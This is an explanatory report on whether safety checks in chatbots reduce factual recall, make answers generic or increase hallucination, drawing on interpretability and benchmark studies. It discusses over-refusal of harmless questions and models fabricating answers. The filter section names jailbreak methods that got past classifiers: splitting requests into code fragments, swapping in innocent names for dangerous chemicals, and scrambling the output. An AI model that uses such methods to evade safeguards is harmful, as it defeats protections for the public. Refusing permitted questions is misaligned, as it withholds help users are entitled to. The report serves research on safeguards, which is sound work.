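# Safety checks, factual recall and generic answers in language models

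## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The companies that offer the chatbots add safety checks meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as building a weapon or writing malicious software. Some checks are separate programs that block dangerous requests. Others are written instructions to the model, or training that makes it decline.

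These checks might also carry a cost for ordinary factual questions. The claim that they do has three parts:

1. Safety checks weaken a model's access to stored facts, meaning facts it can still reproduce in at least one setting close to the text it learned from.
2. Safety checks push answers towards the general, so that the user reads something true of a whole class of cases and not the fact asked for.
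3. Safety checks lead the model to state more falsehoods. A false statement presented as fact is a hallucination.

Suppose a user asks which chemical the Aum Shinrikyo cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The answer, sarin, is in any encyclopedia, but the question mentions a chemical and an attack. If the first part of the claim is right, a model that learned the word "sarin" may fail to produce it. If the second is right, the model may reply only that the attackers used a toxic substance. If the third is right, it may incorrectly name mustard gas.

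Some parts of the claim can be true without the others, and one part makes another less likely. An answer such as "a toxic substance" is vague but true, so a model that gives more generic answers should hallucinate less. Falsehoods increase only if the model fails to recall the fact and gives a specific answer anyway.

### What happens inside a model when it answers

A language model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 0.75 English words per token. The model's context is all the text available to it at one step, including the user's question, the earlier conversation and any accompanying documents. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next.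 A forward pass is one trip through the layers. The software then picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

The layers' behavior depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns patterns and most of its facts from an enormous amount of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it declines to do. Both stages change the same weights, which usually stay fixed once the model is in use.

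A token's hidden state is the list of numbers that represents it partway through a forward pass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the hidden state as a running total, the "residual stream". Each layer's attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) add their outputs to this total. Attention heads move information between tokens, while MLPs work on one token position at a time and often retrieve facts.

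*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) traces the words "Michael Jordan plays" through this machinery. An attention head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers there combine the two names into a representation of one man and add what the weights associate with him, such as playing basketball. Another attention head carries this information to the last position, where "basketball" becomes the likely next token. The example is simplified, and the survey warns that a component researchers have tied to a fact may be only one of several routes to it. The example still illustrates the first part of the claim. Recall, which means producing a stored fact in answer to an ordinary question, takes several steps, and a disturbance at any of them could cause a recall failure while the weights still hold the fact.

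Researchers also treat hidden states as points in a space with many dimensions, where some directions correspond to recognisable ideas. The further a hidden state lies along the "basketball" direction, the more that idea affects what comes next. Refusal also has such a direction.

### Where a check can sit

A safety check can sit outside the model, or it can be part of the model's instructions, written reasoning or weights. Its location limits what it can do to a fact the model has stored.

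An external filter is a separate program or model that inspects the request, the answer or both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against attempts to trick models into harmful answers, formally defines the filter as returning either "allow" or "block". On "block", the system replaces the answer with a stock apology. Because the filter does not change the model's weights, it can withhold "sarin" but cannot erase it from the model. Wang and colleagues measure the burden on ordinary users as extra delay and as a false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly flags or blocks. Some systems instead reroute the flagged request to a different, less capable model.

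Developers also put safety rules into the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives along with the user's message and that the user typically does not see. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classifies the system prompt as an input to the model rather than part of it, since it contains no weights. But attention heads can draw on its tokens during the forward pass, which may change every later hidden state. An instruction could therefore, in principle, disturb recall without changing the weights, and deleting the instruction would end the disturbance.

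Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a model use some of this text to consider whether a request breaks a policy. The chain of thought then becomes context for the answer. A paragraph about the dangers of nerve agents might make the model less likely to produce the name "sarin", or more likely, so the direction of the effect has to be measured.

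The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of AI risks and their management, describes checks in the weights as "baked into the model parameters". They include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, and adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests even in unfamiliar forms. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, or apply "unlearning", which tries to suppress particular knowledge after training. Only checks at this level can destroy a stored fact or keep the model from learning it. They can also affect facts that nobody meant to target, because the model uses the same weights for every topic; the report notes such unintended effects for unlearning. Researchers call the loss of general ability after safety training the "safety tax".

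Commercial products usually combine several of these checks. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a content monitor. It also notes that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about such combinations. Users often cannot tell which check caused a refusal. The report lists a possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness as an open challenge for policymakers.

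### What the user may get instead of the fact

If "sarin" does not appear, the user may get a refusal, a generic answer, a falsehood, or the reply of a weaker model. When the question has been rerouted, the reply gives little evidence about the original model, which may never have processed the question. The switch can be hard to notice because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, a single conversation can already pass between models for other reasons, such as a choice between a standard model and one that reasons at length.

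A model may refuse a request because it looks harmful or forbidden, which is a safety refusal, or because the model lacks the answer, which is an abstention. A safety refusal of a harmless request, such as the question about Tokyo, is a false refusal. Abstaining on that question would suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, though a model can also abstain on a fact it has stored.

Abstentions and safety refusals can read almost alike, and they also partly overlap inside the network. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. Each set contained an unanswerable question (about an invented person, for instance), a sensitive one (about a real person's private details, for instance), and a harmless, answerable version of each. The researchers ran the questions through three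 open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, testing both the original models and versions they had retrained to decline on both grounds. They then averaged the difference in hidden states between the declined questions and their harmless versions, which gave one direction for abstention and one for safety refusal.

The cosine similarity between the two directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected abstentions with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The different grounds for declining separated sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why.

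If that is right, training meant to produce safety refusals could also make a model abstain more often, including on questions about facts it has stored. Son and colleagues did not test this directly, but one of their results is consistent with it. Models gave substantially fewer correct answers to knowledge questions after training on safety refusals first and abstention second, but training in the reverse order preserved their correct answers. The question sets contain only clear cases, which all six models handled as intended, so models may respond differently to borderline questions.

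Generic answers can be compared to human memory. In work published in 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett used "schema" for the framework of past experience from which people reconstruct what they remember. When his subjects retold an unfamiliar folk tale, they kept the gist and lost details. A model's output can look similar, but on present evidence the similarity does not extend to the mechanism. A model may give the gist even when the detail is fully intact in its weights. *Do You Remember?* (2026), a study of models that process images, found Bartlett's pattern in the component that compresses pictures but not in the language model, whose hidden states kept almost no recoverable visual information. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also draws parallels with human memory but does not claim that models work as people do.

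### Why an accuracy score cannot settle the question

The obvious test is to ask a model many factual questions with a safety check and without it, and to see whether accuracy falls. But accuracy mixes two quantities. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced a set of short questions called SimpleQA and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The attempt rate is the share of questions the model tries to answer, and it follows that

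accuracy = attempt rate × accuracy on attempted questions.

A hypothetical model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. An external filter then blocks 20 of the questions, 12 that the model would have answered correctly and 8 that it would have missed. The model now attempts 80 and gets 48 right. Its accuracy over all 100 questions drops from 60% to 48%, although the model has not changed and its accuracy on attempted questions is still 60% (0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48).

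It would be tempting to look only at accuracy on attempted questions, but that figure moves as well if the missing questions are not a fair sample. In every row of this table the model can recall the same 60 facts:

| Invented case | Attempted | Correct | False | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Filter blocks 12 it would get right and 8 it would get wrong | 80 | 48 | 32 | 48% | 60% |
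| Filter blocks 20 it would get right | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Model abstains on 20 it would get wrong | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 75% |

The column of false answers shows a similar problem for the third part of the claim. When the filter blocks 20 questions that the model would have answered correctly, the number of false answers stays at 40, but their share of the answers given rises from 40% to 50%. Whether hallucination has increased therefore depends on which of several rates one uses.

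Real models differ in attempt rate by far more than this. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up the SimpleQA questions and tested that year's leading models on 1,000 of them, without web search. When they attempted an answer, Claude Opus 4 was right 54.1% of the time and GPT-5 was right 53.8% of the time. But Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and GPT-5 attempted 94.6%, so their overall accuracy was 19.2% and 50.9%. The questions cover facts such as an artist's date of birth or a city's longitude, so most of the gap probably reflects abstention rather than safety refusal. The similar accuracy on attempted questions doesn't prove equal recall, since Claude Opus 4 may have skipped the questions it was most likely to miss.

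The grade "not attempted" also covers generic answers. Under the grading rules that Haas and colleagues used, "around 100k" counts as not attempted when the true figure is 120,000, and so does giving the number of Barack Obama's children when the question asked for their names. The grade therefore doesn't distinguish between safety refusals, abstentions and generic answers. Calderon and colleagues separately label answers that are correct at a different level of detail, but leave them out of their scores. They report that such answers, together with unattempted and uncheckable ones, made up less than 5% of the total. Because their prompts asked for only the answer, which discourages vagueness, this figure is weak evidence of how often models are vague in ordinary conversation.

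Calderon and colleagues built their test to distinguish facts a model never learned from facts it learned but fails to recall, since a wrong answer alone does not show which happened. To check for storage, they give a model the opening of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the fact, and have it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right. The model answers without a chain of thought, because reasoning first could let it infer a fact it never stored. To test recall, they ask ordinary questions in two phrasings and in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band first played at the Boardwalk club. Facts that pass the storage test but fail the recall test are recall failures, which remain common even in the strongest models they tried.

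A fair test of the claim therefore needs the same model and the same questions with the check on and off, separate counts for each kind of non-answer, and some measure of whether the model has stored the answers. A high attempt rate also helps. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a line the group adds after every question, telling the model that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that a wrong guess carries no penalty. This discourages abstention, but it doesn't affect an external filter and may not change the behavior of a model whose training makes it refuse.

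Checks in the weights are the hardest to test, because nobody can simply switch them off. The closest substitute for doing so is to test the same model from before safety training, if the developer has released that version. The storage test is also weaker here, because a safety-trained model may refuse to complete a passage about a nerve agent just as it refuses the direct question, and that refusal doesn't show that the model has lost the fact.

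## How models recall stored facts, and what they say when recall fails

Models fail to recall many stored facts even when a question is harmless. Researchers need to know how many of these ordinary failures occur before they can tell how many more a safety check adds.

### How often recall fails on harmless questions

Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile test to separate storage from recall. It covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Two test storage, four test recall, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. Two of the recall questions are direct, following the order of the Wikipedia text, and two reverse that order. Each pair has one formal and one conversational wording. For example, one fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The direct question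 asks for the bassist, and the reversed question asks for the band.

Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered every question eight times with a chain of thought and eight times without, which gave about 4.5 million answers. The score for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers).

A fact counts as recalled only if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four recall questions, whereas one of the two storage questions is enough for it to count as stored. Calderon and colleagues then sort facts into five profiles, using "encoding" for storage and "thinking" for a chain of thought:

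| Profile | Stored? | Recalled without a chain of thought? | Recalled with one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without a chain of thought, and 11–12% with one. Larger models store far more facts than small ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. Recall did not keep pace with storage, so a growing share of the errors were recall failures.

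These figures make recall look somewhat worse than a typical user would find it. A fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as recalled only after four out of four. In the larger models, reversed questions alone accounted for 40–50% of the failures. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its stored facts from reversed questions and 82.9% from direct ones, so it still missed about one in six when asked directly.

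Because g(q) excludes abstentions, a fact can fail the recall test only through wrong answers. A model that fails this test has therefore given false answers about something it has stored, with no safety check causing them. However, the prompts asked for only a short answer, which encourages guessing, and the same models might abstain more often in ordinary conversation.

Models have more trouble recalling obscure facts than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the obscure ones. In the strongest models, missing knowledge now explains only a small part of the errors on obscure facts, though researchers have usually taken such errors as a sign that the model never learned the facts.

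Reversed questions are hard for a similar reason. In multiple choice, they were no harder than direct ones, which is evidence against one explanation of this "reversal curse", that models learn a fact in one direction only. A model that cannot produce the name "Love and Money" may still pick it from a list that includes Deacon Blue and Set the Tone. Multiple choice is therefore a useful extra check on a safety-trained model, because a model that picks the right option much more often than chance has not lost the fact. Wording mattered much less than direction. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between the formal and conversational versions in 104 statistical comparisons.

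With a chain of thought, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. The gains were largest where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, they were 20.1 points on obscure facts and 11.3 points on popular ones. None of the questions requires several steps of reasoning, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help.

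Reasoning before answering more likely helps a model recall a fact because the model writes down related details first. For example, writing about Oasis's early years in Manchester can help it recall the name of the club where the band first played. Calderon and colleagues also considered whether reasoning simply produces more varied guesses, one of which happens to be right. That would make the eight answers to a question less consistent, but in the models that benefited, they became more consistently correct. The benefit may depend on training, since the Gemma 3 models reasoned only because the prompt told them to, and their answers became less reliable.

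A question about a Scottish band should not trigger an external safety filter, so these results are a baseline for judging what safety checks add. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have already had safety training, and WikiProfile does not compare them with versions from before post-training. According to research that Calderon and colleagues cite, post-training may undermine a model's use of older knowledge when it introduces new facts, but it may also teach the model to use what it has already learned.

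### Signals for known and unknown names

When a model fails to recall a fact, it tells the user something false only if it answers anyway. Whether it answers depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal signals of this recognition in two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and reproduced the main results in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

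They asked the models for details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Here x is the hidden state, each d is a direction, each a measures how strongly that direction is active, and b is a constant. Most of the a's are zero, which makes it easier to see what the remaining directions respond to. One direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name direction. The misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine"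 activated the unknown-name direction.

To find out whether these directions affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the hidden state while the chat version of each model was running:

x_new = x + α·d,

where α sets the strength. With the unknown-name direction added, Gemma 2 2B abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also abstained when asked about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced abstentions only slightly, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Effects in the two larger models were weaker. The added vectors were also large, about twice the length of the hidden state itself, so a signal that arises naturally may do much less.

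Ferrando and colleagues found that the later attention heads, which carry attributes such as "basketball" to the end of the question, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Besides producing abstentions, the unknown-name direction reduced this attention when they added it to a known name.

This is the clearest known way a "do not answer" signal could impair recall itself. If the later heads take less information from the name, less reaches the point where the model chooses its answer. The model might still answer, but with a vaguer or false detail. The fact would remain in the weights, so removing the signal should restore recall. However, the experiment measured only a fall in attention, which may be too small to change the answer, and it did not involve a safety check. A check could impair recall this way only if it activated the unknown-name direction, or something with the same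 effect, on names the model knows.

Later work gives reason to doubt that every such signal has much influence. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", a country that does not exist. From the fifth layer on, a simple classifier could separate invented names from real ones perfectly. But adding the average difference between the two groups' hidden states to the model made it abstain less and fabricate more. Amplifying an autoencoder direction for unknown names up to 50-fold did not change how often the model abstained.

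A direction built from the first words of typical answers worked better. It favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", and it reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%. Even this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that produces abstentions. The similarity was almost identical in the model before chat training, so the two directions seem to separate during pre-training.

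The results seem to conflict with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who also used Gemma 2 2B, but the methods may explain the difference. Ferrando and colleagues added a strong direction in the middle layers, while Galeone and colleagues amplified a direction near the end, at layer 22 of 26. A signal can apparently mark a name as unknown without determining how the model responds. So even if a safety check made a familiar name look unfamiliar inside the model, the model would not necessarily abstain or fail to recall facts.

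Recognising a name is also different from having usable facts about the person or place, as *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) stresses. The paper tested classifiers that read a model's hidden states to tell invented names from real ones. Their AUROC, the probability that an invented name gets a higher "invented" score than a real one, ranged from 0.859 to 0.934 across models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier that saw only the characters in the names reached 0.786, so spelling alone partly distinguishes invented names from real ones.

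It is harder to find a signal that shows whether a particular answer is correct. In Gemma 2B, an earlier and smaller model, Ferrando and colleagues looked for directions that predict an error before the model starts its answer. The best one had an AUROC of 0.732. It also responded to text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

A language model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but has little information about the person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default, because a pathway that leads it to reply that it has too little information is active from the start. When a question concerns a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses this pathway and the model answers. The unfamiliar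 name "Michael Batkin" does not trigger the signal, so the model declines.

When Anthropic's researchers overrode the default by activating the "known answer" signal or suppressing the "can't answer" signal, the model replied quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. Recognizing the name switches off the default, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

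If other models work in a similar way, a safety check could make false answers either less or more common. A check that strengthened the default pathway would make a model withhold more stored facts and hallucinate less. If a check instead disrupted the recall of details but not the recognition of names, the model would still answer, and more of its answers would be false. The experiments on Claude do not show which effect safety training has, or whether it has either.

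### Why abstention often comes too late

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision to answer or abstain just before the model produces its first token. At that point every possible token has a logit, a raw score that determines how likely the model is to choose it. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tokens into a set A, which begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and a set C, which contains everything else. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

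Δ(x) = highest logit in C − highest logit in A.

The model leans towards answering when Δ(x) is zero or more and towards abstaining when it is negative. The sign of Δ(x) matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from five model families, on three sets of questions. KUQ contains questions with no definitive answer. In SQuAD 2.0 the model has to answer from a passage that may not contain the answer, and in MuSiQue it has to combine several documents, one of which may be missing. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The margin was still usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models had some information about when they should abstain.

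To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues broke the margin into parts. Because each attention head and MLP adds its output to the hidden state, the margin is approximately a sum:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x).

Each v is the contribution of one component, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining, and κ is the remainder. Nguyen and colleagues then attached an adjustable gate to every component and tuned the gates so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. During tuning, they also pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Most gates moved in the direction they were pushed. Those that stayed open in the closing run belonged to components that promote answering, and those that stayed closed in the opening run belonged to components that promote abstention. These two groups, which the researchers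 call the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

The components that promote answering tend to be in earlier layers. Even when the model eventually abstains, the total builds towards an answer through roughly the first 80% of the layers, before the abstention signals bring it down sharply. When the model wrongly answers an unanswerable question, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, and the late correction is too small to reverse it. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, the abstention signals appeared, but the margin still ended at +3.25.

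The abstention signals are weak as well as late. When Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of the answer-promoting components by ten, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions. But even when they multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by as much as 1,000, the models still gave many false answers to unanswerable questions.

Moderately amplifying the abstention components, by up to three times, cut the rate of wrongly answering from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of wrongly abstaining from 32.0% to 41.5%. If a safety check strengthened abstention in the same way, the model would hallucinate less but also withhold more correct answers. In an accuracy score, that could look like a loss of knowledge.

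Damaging the circuit has a different effect. Switching off the abstention components made the models answer more often. Surprisingly, so did switching off the components that promote answering, which flipped 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components seem to help the model distinguish the two kinds of question as well as push it to answer. Training that accidentally disturbed them could therefore increase hallucination, which is one way the third part of the claim could be true. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine safety training, so this remains a possibility.

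Some of the wrongful abstention is avoidable. A small classifier that used the components' separate contributions made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin, and it reduced wrongful abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. The hidden states evidently contain information that is lost when the model adds the contributions together.

The study has limited bearing on stored facts. Two of the three question sets provide the documents that the model is supposed to use, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which include WikiProfile's recall failures. A model may handle these failures differently, since a stored fact that it fails to recall could still make the question look answerable.

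### What models fall back on

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) compared three fallbacks that models use when they have begun to answer without the right fact. A model may repeat what it has already written, produce degenerate text (rephrasing earlier statements or filling in a pattern with small changes), or hallucinate.

Ivgi and colleagues ran their main test on several families of open models, including Pythia, whose eight sizes were all trained on the same data. The test had 95 questions with short lists of answers, but the prompt usually asked for 25 items. One prompt began a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five. A model that has listed all five must stop, change the subject or fall back on something else.

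Small models mostly repeated themselves. Larger models gave more correct answers, but they also hallucinated where smaller models had repeated themselves. The same shift appeared as Pythia-6.9B was trained. After its first 2 to 4 billion tokens, it mainly repeated facts, and with further training it produced more correct facts and more false ones. Training to follow instructions generally moved models in the same direction. Llama 3 70B was a partial exception because it often stopped early or changed the subject, but about the same proportion of the facts it did give were hallucinations.

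The demand for 25 items does not explain the pattern. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt, repetitions still fell from an average of 16.4 in small Pythia models to 9.7 in large ones, and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2. On questions about invented people, which have no correct answer, models with fewer than a billion weights hallucinated about 15% of their answers, and larger models hallucinated over 30%. The Pythia models never abstained.

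Within a single answer, a model typically lists correct facts first, then false ones, and finally repeats itself. In long texts this happens gradually, as the wording becomes less varied. Adding randomness to the choice of each token reduced repetition but increased hallucinations. It also lost some correct facts, probably because sampling sometimes skipped a correct token that was only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

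Ivgi and colleagues also tried to prevent fallbacks with an instruction. They told instruction-tuned models to complete the list with "facts you are sure of" and to stop when they could not recall more. Nearly all the models hallucinated more with this instruction than without it. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that the models were, in effect, "sure" of the facts they had invented. They conclude that fallbacks are unavoidable in current models, but note that further training on human preferences might change this, and that commercial products add checks that the study did not test.

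Later research has weakened the conclusion about instructions. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain worked fully on GPT-4o but only partly on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also caused abstention on about 10% of answerable items. The paper argues that such instructions remain unreliable when a model's estimate of its own knowledge is wrong, because the error that causes the hallucination also determines whether the model treats the instruction as applicable.

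*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests detailed knowledge about particular people, places and things, and gives every model a similar instruction to say so if it does not know the subject well enough. It also counts a reply as an abstention if it offers only generic disclaimers without the requested details, so its abstention rates may include some vague answers.

Training can more directly change how often models abstain instead of answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for replying "I don't know" when they were uncertain. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Hallucination is therefore more avoidable than Ivgi and colleagues believed, though the reward still has to be set so that it reduces wrong answers without losing too many correct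 ones.

Their tests also cannot show how often models fall back on a generic answer, because a list of names can hardly be vague. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*. They asked four models with 7 to 8 billion weights about invented subjects, across 15 kinds of fact, such as the chief executive of a company or the country of a landmark. When the models answered, they often gave a typical example of the right kind, such as placing the imaginary Tedoso Hall in the United States and the imaginary star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

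Lu and colleagues suspected that this is easier for some kinds of fact than for others. For each kind, they used real examples to fit a single formula that turns the internal representation of a subject, s, into that of its answer, o:

o ≈ W·s + b.

The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. If the formula works well, as it does for the countries of landmarks, a model may be able to apply the general pattern and get a plausible answer without any stored facts about the particular landmark. If it works badly, as it does for chief executives, the general pattern is less helpful. The results fit this idea. The better the formula worked for a kind of fact, the more often the models answered when they should have abstained, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

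Wrong answers about real subjects were also more often of a plausible type where the formula fitted better. For example, one model named Nike as the maker of a camera accessory. Where the formula fitted poorly, models more often invented a name, such as "Salomon Menuhin" for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin.

This is the closest evidence here to the schema-like guesses that Bartlett found in human memory, but the models' answers are specific and can be false, rather than vague and true. "United States", for example, would be false for a real landmark elsewhere. In the Tokyo example, the equivalent would be naming mustard gas because it is a well-known chemical weapon. Pushing a model towards typical answers could therefore increase hallucination, while pushing it towards vague ones should reduce it. However, the evidence from Lu and colleagues is correlational, because they did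 not alter the models' internal representations to test the cause. Models may guess at some kinds of fact simply because those facts have few possible answers.

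## Separate filters that block an answer or hand it to a weaker model

An external filter can keep a fact from the user even when the model would have recalled it. On some subjects this happens often enough to lower test scores, which can make it look as if the model has lost knowledge.

### How a filter works

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that guarded a Claude model with two classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. One examined the user's request and the other the answer. Both were language models retrained solely for this task.

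Training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers then vary these by translating, rephrasing and disguising them, and train the classifiers on the results. The permitted examples help limit false refusals because they include harmless questions on the same subjects as harmful ones.

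When the main model writes an answer, the answer classifier produces a new score after every token. The score estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful, judging from the text so far. If p₁ is the score after one token and p_k the score after k tokens, the system stops the answer when

max(p₁, p₂, …, p_k) > threshold.

One high score is enough to stop an answer, even if the rest of it looks harmless. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer) as possible while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. For example, the filter could add at most half a percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations.

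When a filter fires, the system can block the request before any answer appears, cut off an answer partway through, or send the request to another model. A cut-off answer could resemble a generic one. A user who asked about the Tokyo attack might see an opening sentence about the cult and nothing about sarin.

Attackers learned to get past the separate classifiers. Some split a harmful request into fragments of computer code. Others told the model to use innocent names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore used a classifier that judges the answer together with the request. To save computing, they put a check that needs less of it in front of this classifier.

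This cheap check is a linear probe. It takes the hidden states that the main model has already computed, joins those from all the layers into one long list h, and calculates

score = w·h + b,

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The system smooths the score over neighboring tokens, so that a single odd token does not set it off. If the score is still too high, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

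Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a later model, has a similar two-stage filter for cybersecurity. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the filter checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory from earlier conversations. A document that comes with a harmless question can therefore set it off.

### Why the filter does not affect recall

A linear probe reads the model's hidden states without changing them, whereas Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's answers by adding a direction to the hidden states. If a request scores below the threshold, the model processes the same tokens with the same weights as it would without the filter, so every possible next token keeps the same probability. The filter therefore cannot cause a recall failure, a generic answer or a hallucination on that request.

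A separate filter can't affect the model's recall as long as it sends nothing back to the model. This follows from the design, so it needs no experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future systems could use the classifier's signals when the model picks its tokens. Such a check would no longer be purely external, and it could affect recall.

A filter can also do harm indirectly, if people reword their questions to get past it. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two such disguises affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both disguises broke the request into pieces and made the model write its answer in a scrambled form. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The disguises caused these errors, but a chemist who disguised a harmless question to avoid a false alarm from the filter could get a wrong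 answer to a question the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

Rerouting might have a similar but smaller effect. If the conversation later switches back to the main model, that model's context may include the weaker model's reply and any mistakes in it.

### Delay, computing and false alarms

A filter that can only judge a complete answer makes the user wait. Scoring each token as it arrives avoids most of this delay, because the user can read the answer while the filter checks it.

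The early Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. Cunningham and colleagues compared an updated version of that design with three newer ones:

| Filter design | Computing, relative to the older filter | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
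| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

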